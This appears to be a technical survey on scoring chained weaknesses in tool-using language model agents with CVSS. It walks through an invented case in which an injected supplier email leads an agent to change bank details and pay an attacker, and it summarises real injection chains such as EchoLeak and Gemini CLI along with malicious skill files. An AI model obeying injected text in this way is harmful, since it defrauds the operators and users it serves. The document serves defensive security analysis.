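# Scoring the combined risk of chained weaknesses in language model agents that use tools

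## How small weaknesses in an agent combine

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a person has given it. These agents answer support mail, update sales records, run code and issue refunds. Like any software, they have weaknesses, which are flaws or permissive settings that an attacker could use. Security teams usually score weaknesses one at a time and repair the worst first, but an attacker can use several in a row. A chain is an ordered set of weaknesses in which each one supplies what the next one requires. It can lead to a serious loss even if every weakness in it looks minor. Compound risk is the likelihood and harm of the whole chain, rather than of each weakness separately.

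### Tools, permissions and injected text

An agent acts through tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides these into retrieval tools, which search or read, and execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The system plans, selects a tool, runs it, updates its record of what has happened, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model uses to choose its next step.

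A tool call, the middle step of that loop, is a single request by the agent to outside software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include low-risk reads as well as high-consequence writes. This broad definition is useful for studying chains, because an attacker's text often enters the agent through a routine read. The paper describes an inbox, for example, as both a resource the agent needs permission to open and a source of hostile instructions.

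Permissions are rules on what an agent may do, and they can be enforced or written in natural language. Software outside the model checks an enforced permission before an action goes through. A natural-language permission is a sentence, usually in the operator's prompt, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Even enforced permissions can check less than they appear to. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three widely available agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values inside each call against a policy before the call runs. A type check that rejects a malformed account number will still accept a well-formed one that belongs to a thief. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher who tested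 no live service, presents the gap as a design choice that leaves the missing check to developers, who can add it themselves.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data could not run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David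 C therefore thinks that developers may never remove prompt injection entirely, and that they should try to reduce its likelihood and its consequences instead.

### Why the links meet in an agent

Ordinary business software separates functions that an agent combines. A mail program displays messages from strangers but cannot make payments, while a payment system holds the credentials and accepts instructions through forms that its designers built. A programmer decides in advance which data can pass between them and by what route. According to Kim and colleagues, programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate the movement of data in traditional systems, whereas in an agent data can flow from any untrusted input to any output, including the next tool call.

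An agent reads untrusted text, holds credentials and decides its own next step. Because one program does all three, a weakness in how it handles mail can lead directly to a weakness in how it handles payments, even if nobody wrote code to connect the two. The attacker does not need to find a technical route between them. The model assembles the route itself, using the same ability that lets it complete legitimate tasks nobody scripted.

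EchoLeak, an attack on an enterprise assistant, shows how weaknesses can combine beyond the simplest laboratory cases. Kim and colleagues describe how a malicious document arrived in an email, its content passed through the agent's retrieval system, and sensitive data ended up on a server the attacker controlled, all without any action by the user. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists the same attack under a single heading, the hijacking of an agent's goal. (OWASP is a non-profit project that publishes security guidance for software.) Both descriptions are fair, but a catalogue with one heading per attack records EchoLeak once, while tracing the attack through the system reveals an untrusted entry point, an unrestricted flow of data and a way for data to leave. Someone could have found, scored and perhaps dismissed each of these weaknesses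 separately.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so it could store statistics there. It could also write debugging output to any file the user named. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

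A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Hardy concluded that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to keep them apart. His account is also an early example of harmless parts combining to create a fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and the licence had a sensible purpose. The fault appeared only when the company put the two together, and finding it in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

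*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) turns the idea into a test. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it hands over the figures.

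That test depends on a user having logged in and made a request. Prompt injection needs a wider version because the author of a hostile email never logs in, and the person the agent is working for may be authorized to use the resource, in which case checking that person's permissions would find nothing wrong. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person who delegated the task.

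Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file that both identified the file and carried the right to write to it, so that the compiler could write the user's output only with the user's authority. David C doubts that anything comparable will work inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends limits outside the model, and cites with approval a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no privileged tools. The rule is sound, but it restricts a task many firms want agents to do, which is to read mail from outsiders and then act on it.

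### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity describes how much harm a weakness could cause if exploited and how easy it is to exploit. Likelihood is the chance that someone will exploit it, or that an attempt will succeed. Risk combines likelihood and harm, so a modest weakness that criminals use every day may carry much more risk than a severe one that nobody can profit from.

The severity of an agent's weakness can be a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed. Mellafe Zuvic reports a benchmark of 27 models that measured how often each attempted an unauthorised tool call when injected text presented the call as part of the user's task. The average rate was 0.603 for twelve cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 0.189 for fifteen flagship models, with individual models ranging from 0 to 1. The benchmark counted attempts in a sandbox, where no theft could occur. Even so, two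 agents that differ only in their model could have the same weakness, with the same consequences, but very different chances of falling to an attack.

Analysts usually score the severity of a weakness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, a non-profit organisation for incident response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies the current version, 4.0. An analyst answers a fixed list of questions, called metrics, about the weakness. The exploitability metrics cover what an attack requires, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, needs an account or depends on a user doing something. The impact metrics cover what the attack damages. The answers form a vector, a string of abbreviations that a fixed procedure converts into a score from 0 to 10. Scores above zero fall into four bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium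 (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

CVSS 4.0 scores are based on a ranking rather than a measurement. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted some 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ordered them using the method that chess federations use to rank players. Experts would therefore tend to rank a weakness that scores 8 above one that scores 4, but the scores give no reason to expect twice the loss.

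FIRST also warns against assessing risk from the base score alone, which is the part that describes the weakness itself. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the explanatory page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Users can refine a base score with information about current attacks and their own systems, which in FIRST's view brings the result much closer to risk. The NVD publishes only the base score and leaves that refinement to users. Monetary loss is among the factors that FIRST places outside CVSS, which is a problem when scoring an agent whose most obvious danger is paying the wrong person.

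### A purchasing agent with three weaknesses

Later sections all test their scoring methods on the following invented case. A company runs a purchasing agent that reads emails from suppliers, edits supplier records and releases payments of up to 10,000 euros without sign-off. The agent has three weaknesses.

- **W1:** the model may follow text in an email as an instruction.
- **W2:** the rule "change bank details only when the request looks genuine" is a sentence in the prompt, and the record tool does not check it.
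- **W3:** the payment tool checks the amount but not whether the supplier's bank details have just changed.

Suppose that, without W1, the agent would treat emails only as information, and only the company's staff could start a change to a record. W2 would then expose the record only to people who already have permission to edit it. W3 would also do no harm on its own, because a payment to a correct record reaches the supplier the company owes. With W1 alone, the agent might obey stray text and misfile an invoice or write a foolish reply, but it could not alter a bank account or misdirect a payment. A reviewer who saw these weaknesses in three separate reports, about mail, prompts and payments, could reasonably rank each of them near the bottom.

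Now suppose an outsider sends an email posing as a real supplier that has an unpaid invoice for 8,400 euros. The email says that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells the agent to update the record and then settle the invoice today. The agent reads the email and treats this instruction as part of its task (W1). It considers whether the request looks genuine, finds the supplier's name, the right invoice number and a plausible explanation, and calls the record tool, which stores the new account number without a check of its own (W2). The agent then calls the payment tool. Because the amount is under the limit and the invoice is real, the tool sends 8,400 euros to the outsider (W3), and the company still owes the supplier.

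| Weakness | What it requires | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| W1, the entry link | An email that the agent will read | Influence over the agent's next tool calls |
| W2 | Influence over an edit to a supplier record | The outsider's account number in that record |
| W3, the final link | A false account number and an invoice within the limit | Money in the outsider's account |

The attack needs every link, in this order. If the payment tool held all payments for a few days after a change of bank details, the false number would stay in the record until someone noticed it. If the record tool required confirmation by telephone, the email could at most speed up a payment to the real supplier. Closing W1 would stop the attack at the start, but by David C's argument it is the one link that the company cannot count on closing. In Dehghantanha's terms, W1 and W2 are enablers, which extend what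 the attacker can do, and the payment produces the outcome, which here is fraud.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated something close to the middle of this chain. He built a mock merchant system with real LangChain tools and fed it a tool call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. The toolkit's default path carried out the change. A control that checked the account against a list of verified ones, held outside the model's reach, refused the identical call. He wrote the hostile call by hand, so the test shows what the software does once a model has gone wrong but doesn't measure how often models do. The control would also need some adjustment here. Suppliers do change banks, so somebody has to add new accounts to the list, and if the agent could do that because of an email, the control would no longer protect the company.

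Two features of the example make it harder to score. First, the 10,000-euro limit applies to each payment, but the set-up does not limit the number of payments, so five diverted invoices of 9,000 euros would cost 45,000 euros. Second, the links are not independent. The email that steers the agent also supplies most of the evidence the model uses to judge whether the request is genuine. A well-made forgery therefore improves the attacker's chances at both W1 and W2, and testing the two separately could give misleading results.

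If the company lists three minor findings, its record of its own risks will omit the theft. A single high score would include the theft but wouldn't show whether the attack works once in two attempts or once in two thousand. To estimate the expected loss, the company would need to know how often the attack works on this model with these emails, and it may have no way to find out. It is therefore unclear what score, if any, the chain should get.

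## How CVSS scores a chain

FIRST designed CVSS to rate one vulnerability at a time. Attackers often use several, so both FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* and its guide to version 4.0 include a short passage on vulnerability chaining. FIRST offers the method only as guidance and calls chaining "not a formal metric", so a CVSS vector has no field for it.

The rule applies when an attacker can exploit a vulnerability only after meeting some precondition, such as exploiting another one first. The analyst may then write one vector for the whole chain, using its least restrictive exploitability metrics and most severe impact metrics. FIRST allows this but does not require it, and expects the analyst to name the chained vulnerabilities and list their separate scores beside the combined one. An analyst can identify related vulnerabilities by their numbers in CVE,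 the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or by their types in CWE, a catalogue of common kinds of weakness. Analysts scoring agents will often have to use the type, because a CVE entry normally describes a product with many users. W2, a sentence in one company's prompt, would not have a CVE entry.

### FIRST's example

The guide to version 3.1 illustrates the rule with two vulnerabilities, A and B. Vulnerability A lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine do serious damage to it. Vulnerability B lets a remote attacker with no account run code on the machine, with Low impact, if a local user does something to complete the attack.

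An attacker who exploits B gains the local access that A requires. FIRST therefore gives the chain the exploitability of B and the impact of A:

| Metric | A | B | B then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Local | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | Low | Low |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low | None | None |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Required | Required |
| Scope (S), explained below | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
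| Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A) | High | Low | High |

A vector abbreviates these answers. For example, UI:R means that user interaction is required, and UI:N means that it is not. The guide prints its vectors without scores, but the standard formula gives 7.8 for A, 6.3 for B and 8.8 for the chain.

The example does not quite follow the rule. B requires user interaction and A does not, so an analyst who took the least restrictive value of every metric would enter UI:N and get a score of 9.8, which is Critical instead of High. FIRST kept UI:R, and the version 4.0 guide also keeps B's interaction requirement. The rule's wording suggests a metric-by-metric reading, in which the chain takes the easiest value of each metric from any link, but the example supports an entry-link reading, in which the chain takes all its exploitability metrics from the link that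 the attacker reaches first.

For this pair, the example makes more sense than the wording. The attacker cannot reach A without B, and B does not work until a user acts. A's value of None means only that exploiting A requires no further user action, so a vector with UI:N would describe an attack that these two vulnerabilities do not permit. The metric-by-metric reading is easier to apply because an analyst can use it without knowing the order of the links. Its result is never lower than the entry-link score, so it gives a cautious upper bound, though it describes the attack poorly.

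### Scoring the purchasing agent

Version 4.0 looks up its scores in a table built from expert rankings, whereas anyone can work out a version 3.1 score by hand. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. If scope is unchanged, then

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Base score = Exploitability + Impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

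If the impact is zero, the score is zero as well. Each answer in the vector has a fixed weight.

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

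An analyst has to make some assumptions to score the purchasing agent. W1 needs no privileges, because anyone can email the agent. It does need user interaction if we assume that an employee starts the agent each time it processes the inbox. By itself, W1 can at worst misfile an invoice, so its integrity impact is Low. W2 needs the Low privileges of a staff member who can request a change to a record, and its impact is also Low because it affects one field. Exploiting W3 directly would take High privileges over the payment process. Its attack complexity is also High, because a false account number must already be in the record and an invoice must be due. Its integrity impact is High because the money goes to the wrong person.

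For W1, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. Their sum, 4.25, rounds up to 4.3. The same procedure gives the other scores.

| | Vector | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N | 2.84 | 1.41 | 4.3 (Medium) |
| W2 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N | 2.84 | 1.41 | 4.3 (Medium) |
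| W3 | AV:N/AC:H/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N | 0.71 | 3.60 | 4.4 (Medium) |
| Chain, entry-link reading | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N | 2.84 | 3.60 | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Chain, metric-by-metric reading | Same as the entry-link vector, but with UI:N | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 (High) |

Under either reading, the chain scores well above the individual weaknesses, so the rule brings the theft to the company's attention. The analyst's choice of reading matters if the company uses a threshold to decide which scores are acceptable. The payment card industry's security standard adopted a threshold in 2007. According to FIRST, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Each of the three weaknesses would fail that test on its own. With a threshold of 7.0, the start of the High band, all three would pass, and the chain would pass or fail depending on the reading.

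The scores depend just as much on the assumption about the employee. If the agent worked through its inbox unprompted, W1 would need no user interaction and would score 5.3, and the chain would score 7.5 on both readings. A vendor might sell the agent in both forms. FIRST allows separate scores for different versions of a product, but requires the highest if the vendor publishes only one score.

Neither reading accounts for the difficulty of later links. If the company made W2 harder to exploit, raising its attack complexity from Low to High, W2's own score would fall from 4.3 to 3.1, in the Low band, but the chain would still score 6.5 or 7.5. The chain score would also stay the same if the attack needed three more links of the same kind, each of which might fail. Closing W3 completely does lower the score, because the remaining chain of W1 and W2 has only a Low impact. That chain scores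 4.3 on the entry-link reading or 5.3 on the metric-by-metric reading. A company that judged its repairs by the chain score would therefore see no benefit from making W2 or W3 harder to exploit unless it closed the link completely. A later section covers scores for a whole attack path, which are meant to include these difficulties.

The company can use the environmental metrics to adjust the score for its own circumstances. One of these, the integrity requirement, records how much the accuracy of the data matters to the company, and FIRST recommends High for devices that hold monetary transaction data. A High rating multiplies the integrity weight by 1.5, which raises the chain's impact from 3.60 to 5.39 and its score to 8.3 on the entry-link reading or 9.3 on the metric-by-metric reading. The adjustment reflects the importance of payment data in general, so it is the same whether the agent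 can pay out 100 euros or 10,000.

### Where the impact stops

An analyst also has to decide how far to follow the consequences of a single weakness. FIRST tells analysts to stop at a reasonable final impact that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Its guide compares two flaws that both reveal an administrator's password. In one, a remote attacker obtains the password from a web server, but the analyst does not know whether the attacker has anywhere to use it. The analyst therefore counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the flaw scores 7.5. In the other, the attacker already has an account on the machine and can log back in as the administrator, so the analyst counts High impact on integrity and availability too. This flaw scores 7.8, even though the attacker needs more access to begin.

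FIRST scores reading a password and logging in with it as one vulnerability, even though they are two steps. An analyst could treat W1 the same way. If the analyst knows only that the model may obey text in an email, the misfiled invoice is the only impact counted, and W1 scores 4.3. If the analyst has also examined the record and payment tools and found that neither would stop the theft, W1 alone has a High impact on integrity and scores 6.5, the same as the chain under the entry-link reading.

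The score of a prompt injection weakness therefore depends on how much the analyst knows about the agent's other tools. For an agent with twenty tools, the analyst would have to work out what an attacker could do with each one and with several in succession. If someone later connected a payment tool, the old score for W1 would be out of date, even if the agent still handled mail in the same way.

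Analysts will find it harder to decide when to be confident about an outcome that depends on a model's choices. The rule concerns what the attacker can achieve, not how often. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* adds that a base score assumes the reasonable worst case across deployments. If a model obeyed one hostile email in five, an attacker who could send more emails would still get the money, so the theft should count in full. If the model never obeyed in testing, the analyst would have less reason to be confident that the attacker could get the money.

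Companies that publish agent toolkits have to score flaws without knowing which tools their customers will connect. The closest guidance is FIRST's advice on software libraries. It says an analyst scoring a library should assume a reasonable worst case, including high privileges if programs might run it that way, and should state the assumption. Whoever builds a product with the library then scores the flaw again for that product. If the product never uses the faulty function, the score is 0. By analogy, a toolkit's customer would have to rescore the flaw for its own agent. A flaw that lets injected text choose a tool call could be Critical in the toolkit's advisory but minor in an agent that can only look up opening hours.

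### Vulnerable and subsequent systems

Some attacks harm a system other than the one with the flaw. In CVSS 3.1 the analyst records this by setting scope to Changed, which means that a weakness in a component under one security authority affects resources under another. A security authority here is whatever grants and manages privileges, such as an operating system or a database application. A change of scope replaces the impact formula. If S stands for the expression in square brackets in the earlier formula, then

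Impact = 7.52 × (S − 0.029) − 3.25 × (S − 0.02)^15

and the analyst multiplies the sum of exploitability and impact by 1.08 before applying the cap. The weights for Low and High privileges also rise, to 0.68 and 0.50.

Version 4.0 drops scope. The analyst instead rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the system that contains the flaw (the vulnerable system) and once for any other systems the attack harms (subsequent systems). FIRST gives examples of what counts as a subsequent system. If a program escapes from a virtual machine and deletes files on the host, the host is a subsequent system. If an attacker reaches a database through a flaw in a web application that shares credentials with it, the database usually isn't one. If an application gives users access to a resource shared with other components, misuse of that access doesn't count as harm to a subsequent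 system either, because the application already has a valid path across the trust boundary.

Analysts could disagree about how these examples apply to agents. The purchasing agent resembles the web application and its database in that it holds working credentials for the supplier records and the payment tool, and on that basis the analyst would treat everything as one vulnerable system. But the finance department may run payments as a separate service, with its own logins and its own rules about who can pay whom. The payment service would then be more like a subsequent system, which the agent harms by passing it an outsider's instructions. In version 4.0, the theft would be scored as High integrity impact on the vulnerable system (VI:H) in the first case and on a subsequent system (SI:H) in the second. In version 3.1, changing the scope would raise the chain's score from 6.5 to 7.4 on the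 entry-link reading, and from 7.5 to 8.6 on the metric-by-metric reading.

A chain is harder to score when it crosses systems, which doesn't happen in FIRST's example because A and B affect the same machine. Suppose the analyst treats the agent and the payment tool as separate systems. W3's own vector records the loss as VI:H because the payment tool is the vulnerable system. But the chain begins in the agent, which makes the payment tool a subsequent system, so the analyst needs to record the loss as SI:H instead. Copying W3's impact metrics into the chain's vector, as the rule suggests, would place the harm in the wrong system.

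Version 4.0 does describe some parts of the attack better. Its passive level of user interaction, for a person who takes part without doing anything unusual, fits the employee who starts the mail run. It also separates attack requirements, the conditions that must already hold, from the effort of getting round defences. The unpaid invoice is one such condition, but the entry-link reading leaves it out because it belongs to W3.

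### Three published cases

Quarkslab, a security company, found a chain in a customer's live system during a simulated attack and reproduced it in a mock medical assistant. The system was a chatbot rather than an agent with tools, but the chain shows how a model's weakness can combine with ordinary web flaws. The website did not check the chatbot's output before displaying it, so an attacker with a low-privileged account could make the page run a script. The script could read the cookie that kept users logged in because the cookie lacked its usual protections. The site also did not check who owned a conversation, so the attacker could send the script to someone else by sharing a link. If an administrator opened the link, the attacker could take over the administrator's account.

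Quarkslab calls the individual links "modest" and gives no CVSS score for any of them or for the chain. The script was harmless in the attacker's own conversation, so an analyst who ignored the other flaws would find no impact on anyone else and score it 0.

Both readings of the rule leave out a user action that this chain requires. The attacker can plant the script without help from any user, so the entry link has UI:N. With Low privileges, High impact on all three properties and scope unchanged, the score is 8.8, and the metric-by-metric reading gives the same result. But the attack fails unless the administrator opens the link, and including that requirement in the chain's vector lowers the score to 8.0. The entry-link reading worked for FIRST's example because the user's action came first, whereas here it comes later in the chain. An accurate vector has to include every requirement that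 remains after the attacker has used the earlier links, wherever it occurs in the chain.

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot introduced earlier, does have official scores. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker emailed an instruction, Copilot's tendency to follow retrieved text let the attacker influence what it looked up in the organisation's content, and an outbound request carried the data away. Aim Security, which found the attack, also describes it as a chain on its *EchoLeak* page and reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. In the company's longer account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) adds that Aim Security disclosed several chains involving the vulnerability.

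The CVE catalogue covers the whole chain in one entry, CVE-2025-32711, and doesn't score the links separately. According to the change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scored the entry 9.3 in June 2025 and the NVD scored it 7.5 a month later. Both judged that an attacker could work over a network without an account, special conditions or any action by a user, and that the impact on confidentiality was High. They differed on scope, which Microsoft set to Changed and the NVD to Unchanged, and on the impact on integrity, which Microsoft set to Low and the NVD to None. Changing only the scope in the NVD's vector raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the integrity impact brings it to 9.3. More than half the gap therefore comes from their disagreement over whether Copilot and the data it exposed belong to the same security authority.

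Both scorers rated the attack complexity Low, although *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, reports that the attack bypassed multiple defences. Version 4.0 defines attack complexity by the effort needed to get round such defences, so an analyst using it could justify High. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed the version 4.0 score as pending in August 2025.

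Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent, which developers also run in automated pipelines that review code or sort issue reports from outsiders. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an advisory dated 24 April, covers two weaknesses in the agent. When it ran without a person present, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded configuration files from there. In a mode that developers might use for such pipelines, it also ignored detailed limits on which commands it could run. The advisory describes these as separate routes to running an attacker's code, one through a malicious configuration file and the other through prompt injection. Neither weakness supplies what the other requires, so the two do not form a chain. But the prompt injection route is itself a chain, because injected text steers the model towards a command and the ignored limit lets that command run.

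The advisory gives a single CVSS 3.1 score of 10.0, with no separate scores for the folder trust, the ignored limits or the model's susceptibility to injected text. Exploitability and impact come to 10.7 before the cap of 10. Two months later, Google Cloud filed a CVE record, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (MITRE, 2026), that describes only the configuration file weakness. Its CVSS 4.0 score is also 10, with High impact on both vulnerable and subsequent systems. Because that weakness alone scores 10, a combined score could not show how much danger the other route adds.

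The configuration file weakness also has a lower score. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists it at 10.0 under version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537*, a software vendor's page, shows the 7.8 with a Local attack vector and required user interaction, whereas Google Cloud chose Network for the attack vector and None for user interaction. FIRST's guidance could support either attack vector. The vector is Network if the component that receives hostile data over a network contains the flaw, and Local if that component passes the data to another one that contains it.

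The same choice arises with W1. An agent that collects its own mail resembles a web browser, and FIRST would score a flaw in a browser as Network. If a separate mail program saved the messages to disk for the agent to read, Local would fit better. W1 would then score 3.3, and the chain would score 5.5 on the entry-link reading. The chain would still score 7.5 on the metric-by-metric reading, because W2 and W3 would supply the Network value even though the outsider has no direct access to either.

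## Scoring permissions written in ordinary language

The CVSS calculation gave W2 a score of 4.3, treating a sentence in a prompt like a fault in a program. No code enforces the rule "change bank details only when the request looks genuine". Whether the model follows it depends on which model is used and what else is in its context, and CVSS has no metric for either.

### Where written permissions occur

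Developers usually put general rules, such as W2, in the system prompt, the standing text placed before everything else the model reads. They also write permissions into tool descriptions, short texts explaining what each tool does and when to call it. A refund tool's description might include the note "use only when the customer has returned the item". If the tool checks nothing itself, only the model's reading of that note prevents an undeserved refund.

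Skill files are a newer place for such rules. A skill is a package that teaches an agent a task. On OpenClaw, an open platform for agents, the core of each package is a file called SKILL.md with instructions in ordinary language, and the package may also include scripts and settings. Anyone can publish a skill on the platform's marketplace, ClawHub. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* that OpenClaw has more than 60,000 skills, and that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, placed 1,184 malicious skills on the marketplace despite its official checks. An agent that installs a skill takes on permissions written by a stranger, whereas the purchasing company wrote W2 itself.

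An enforced permission is a calculation on the values in a tool call. The same call gets the same result as long as the data behind the rule is the same, and a tester can find the exact point at which the result changes. A written permission enters the model in the same stream of text as the email it is supposed to govern, so an attacker can supply text that argues against it, and can sometimes rewrite the permission itself. In one of Hossain and colleagues' sandbox tests, hostile requests led an agent to overwrite the SKILL.md of a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu with the attacker's text. The agent also scheduled ten recurring jobs and stored invented benchmark results in its memory, all within 23 seconds. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A newer model might have refused the requests, but the agent would still have been able to write to the file that held the permissions.

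### W2 under the exploitability metrics

The attack vector is fairly easy to score as Network because the outsider's text arrives by email, though the doubts about separate mail programs that affect W1 also apply here.

The User Interaction metric in CVSS counts only people other than the attacker. If a clerk had read the email and changed the record, an analyst could have entered Required. When a model makes the same mistake, CVSS treats the model as part of the vulnerable software. No person takes part at that step, so the value becomes None, which raises the score.

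Privileges required could be None, Low or High. CVSS bases this value on what the attacker holds before the attack, so the agent's own write access to every supplier record should not count as a reason to enter High. The choice between None and Low depends on whether the analyst includes W1 when scoring W2. The earlier calculation used Low because it covered W2 without W1 and so assumed that only staff could ask for a change. The sender of the email has no account with the company, which suggests None, but an analyst who enters None is already scoring part of the chain because that value takes W1 into account.

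Attack complexity is the hardest metric to score. In version 3.1 it is High when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and Low otherwise. The score depends partly on how the rule is worded. A good forgery could satisfy "looks genuine", whereas "only after the supplier has confirmed by telephone" would require the attacker to convince the model that a call had taken place. The record tool checks neither whether the email is genuine nor whether the call happened. Even with fixed wording, the same email may fail in one run and work in the next, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and small changes in the surrounding text can alter its decision. An attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one success, which favours Low. If the company blocks a sender after one suspicious message, High is easier to justify. An update to the model may also change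 the correct score, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

With Network access, no user interaction and a Low impact on integrity, the possible scores for W2 are as follows.

| Privileges required | Attack complexity Low | Attack complexity High |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Low | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| High | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The value of 5.3 best fits an outsider who can send repeated emails. Even without the mistaken High row, two careful analysts' scores could differ by more than two points and fall in different severity bands.

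There may also be no defect to report. The record tool works as its designers intended, and the sentence states what the company meant. An ordinary vulnerability report lists a product, the affected versions and the fixed version. A useful report on W2 would need the exact sentence, the model, its settings and the tools available to it, and a change to any of these could make the report wrong. The company can keep the entry in its own register, but it would have trouble comparing the score with anyone else's.

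### Fifty-six attacks with similar vectors

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scores can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety limits, one with access to the model's internals and one without. The others were prompt injection, evasion (altering inputs to mislead the model), copying a model or extracting its data, working out whether particular data was in its training set, and poisoning or backdoors.

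Every attack was scored with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD rates five factors, including damage and reproducibility, each out of ten. The OWASP Risk Rating covers factors such as the attacker's skill and the harm to a firm's reputation. SSVC sorts vulnerabilities by how urgently someone should act.

GPT-4o, a 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI did the scoring. Mansour Bahar and Wazan combined the models' answers and reviewed their reasoning. As a trial, they had the models score nine known software vulnerabilities and compared the results with official assessments. The CVSS vectors fully matched in seven cases and differed by one metric in the other two, while the SSVC answers fully matched in only one case. The trial is weak evidence that the models can score a new attack, because all nine vulnerabilities have CVE numbers from 2014 to 2019 and their official CVSS vectors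 could have been in the training data.

The researchers measured how much each CVSS metric varied using entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value and rises as the values become more mixed. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and the exception was a poisoning attack. Privileges required and user interaction were None for most attacks. Attack complexity was the only CVSS metric that varied much. The other systems had a similar problem. SSVC, for instance, put 53 attacks in the same category for the state of exploitation. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

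Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that most individual CVSS metrics hardly vary. The total scores do vary, with the eight prompt injection attacks ranging from 5.9 to 9.3 across three severity bands. Some printed totals are also wrong. Three jailbreaks that need no access to the model's internals have printed scores of 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4, but the standard formula gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7 for their vectors. Correcting them widens the range for this type of jailbreak from 5.4–8.2 to 3.7–8.2.

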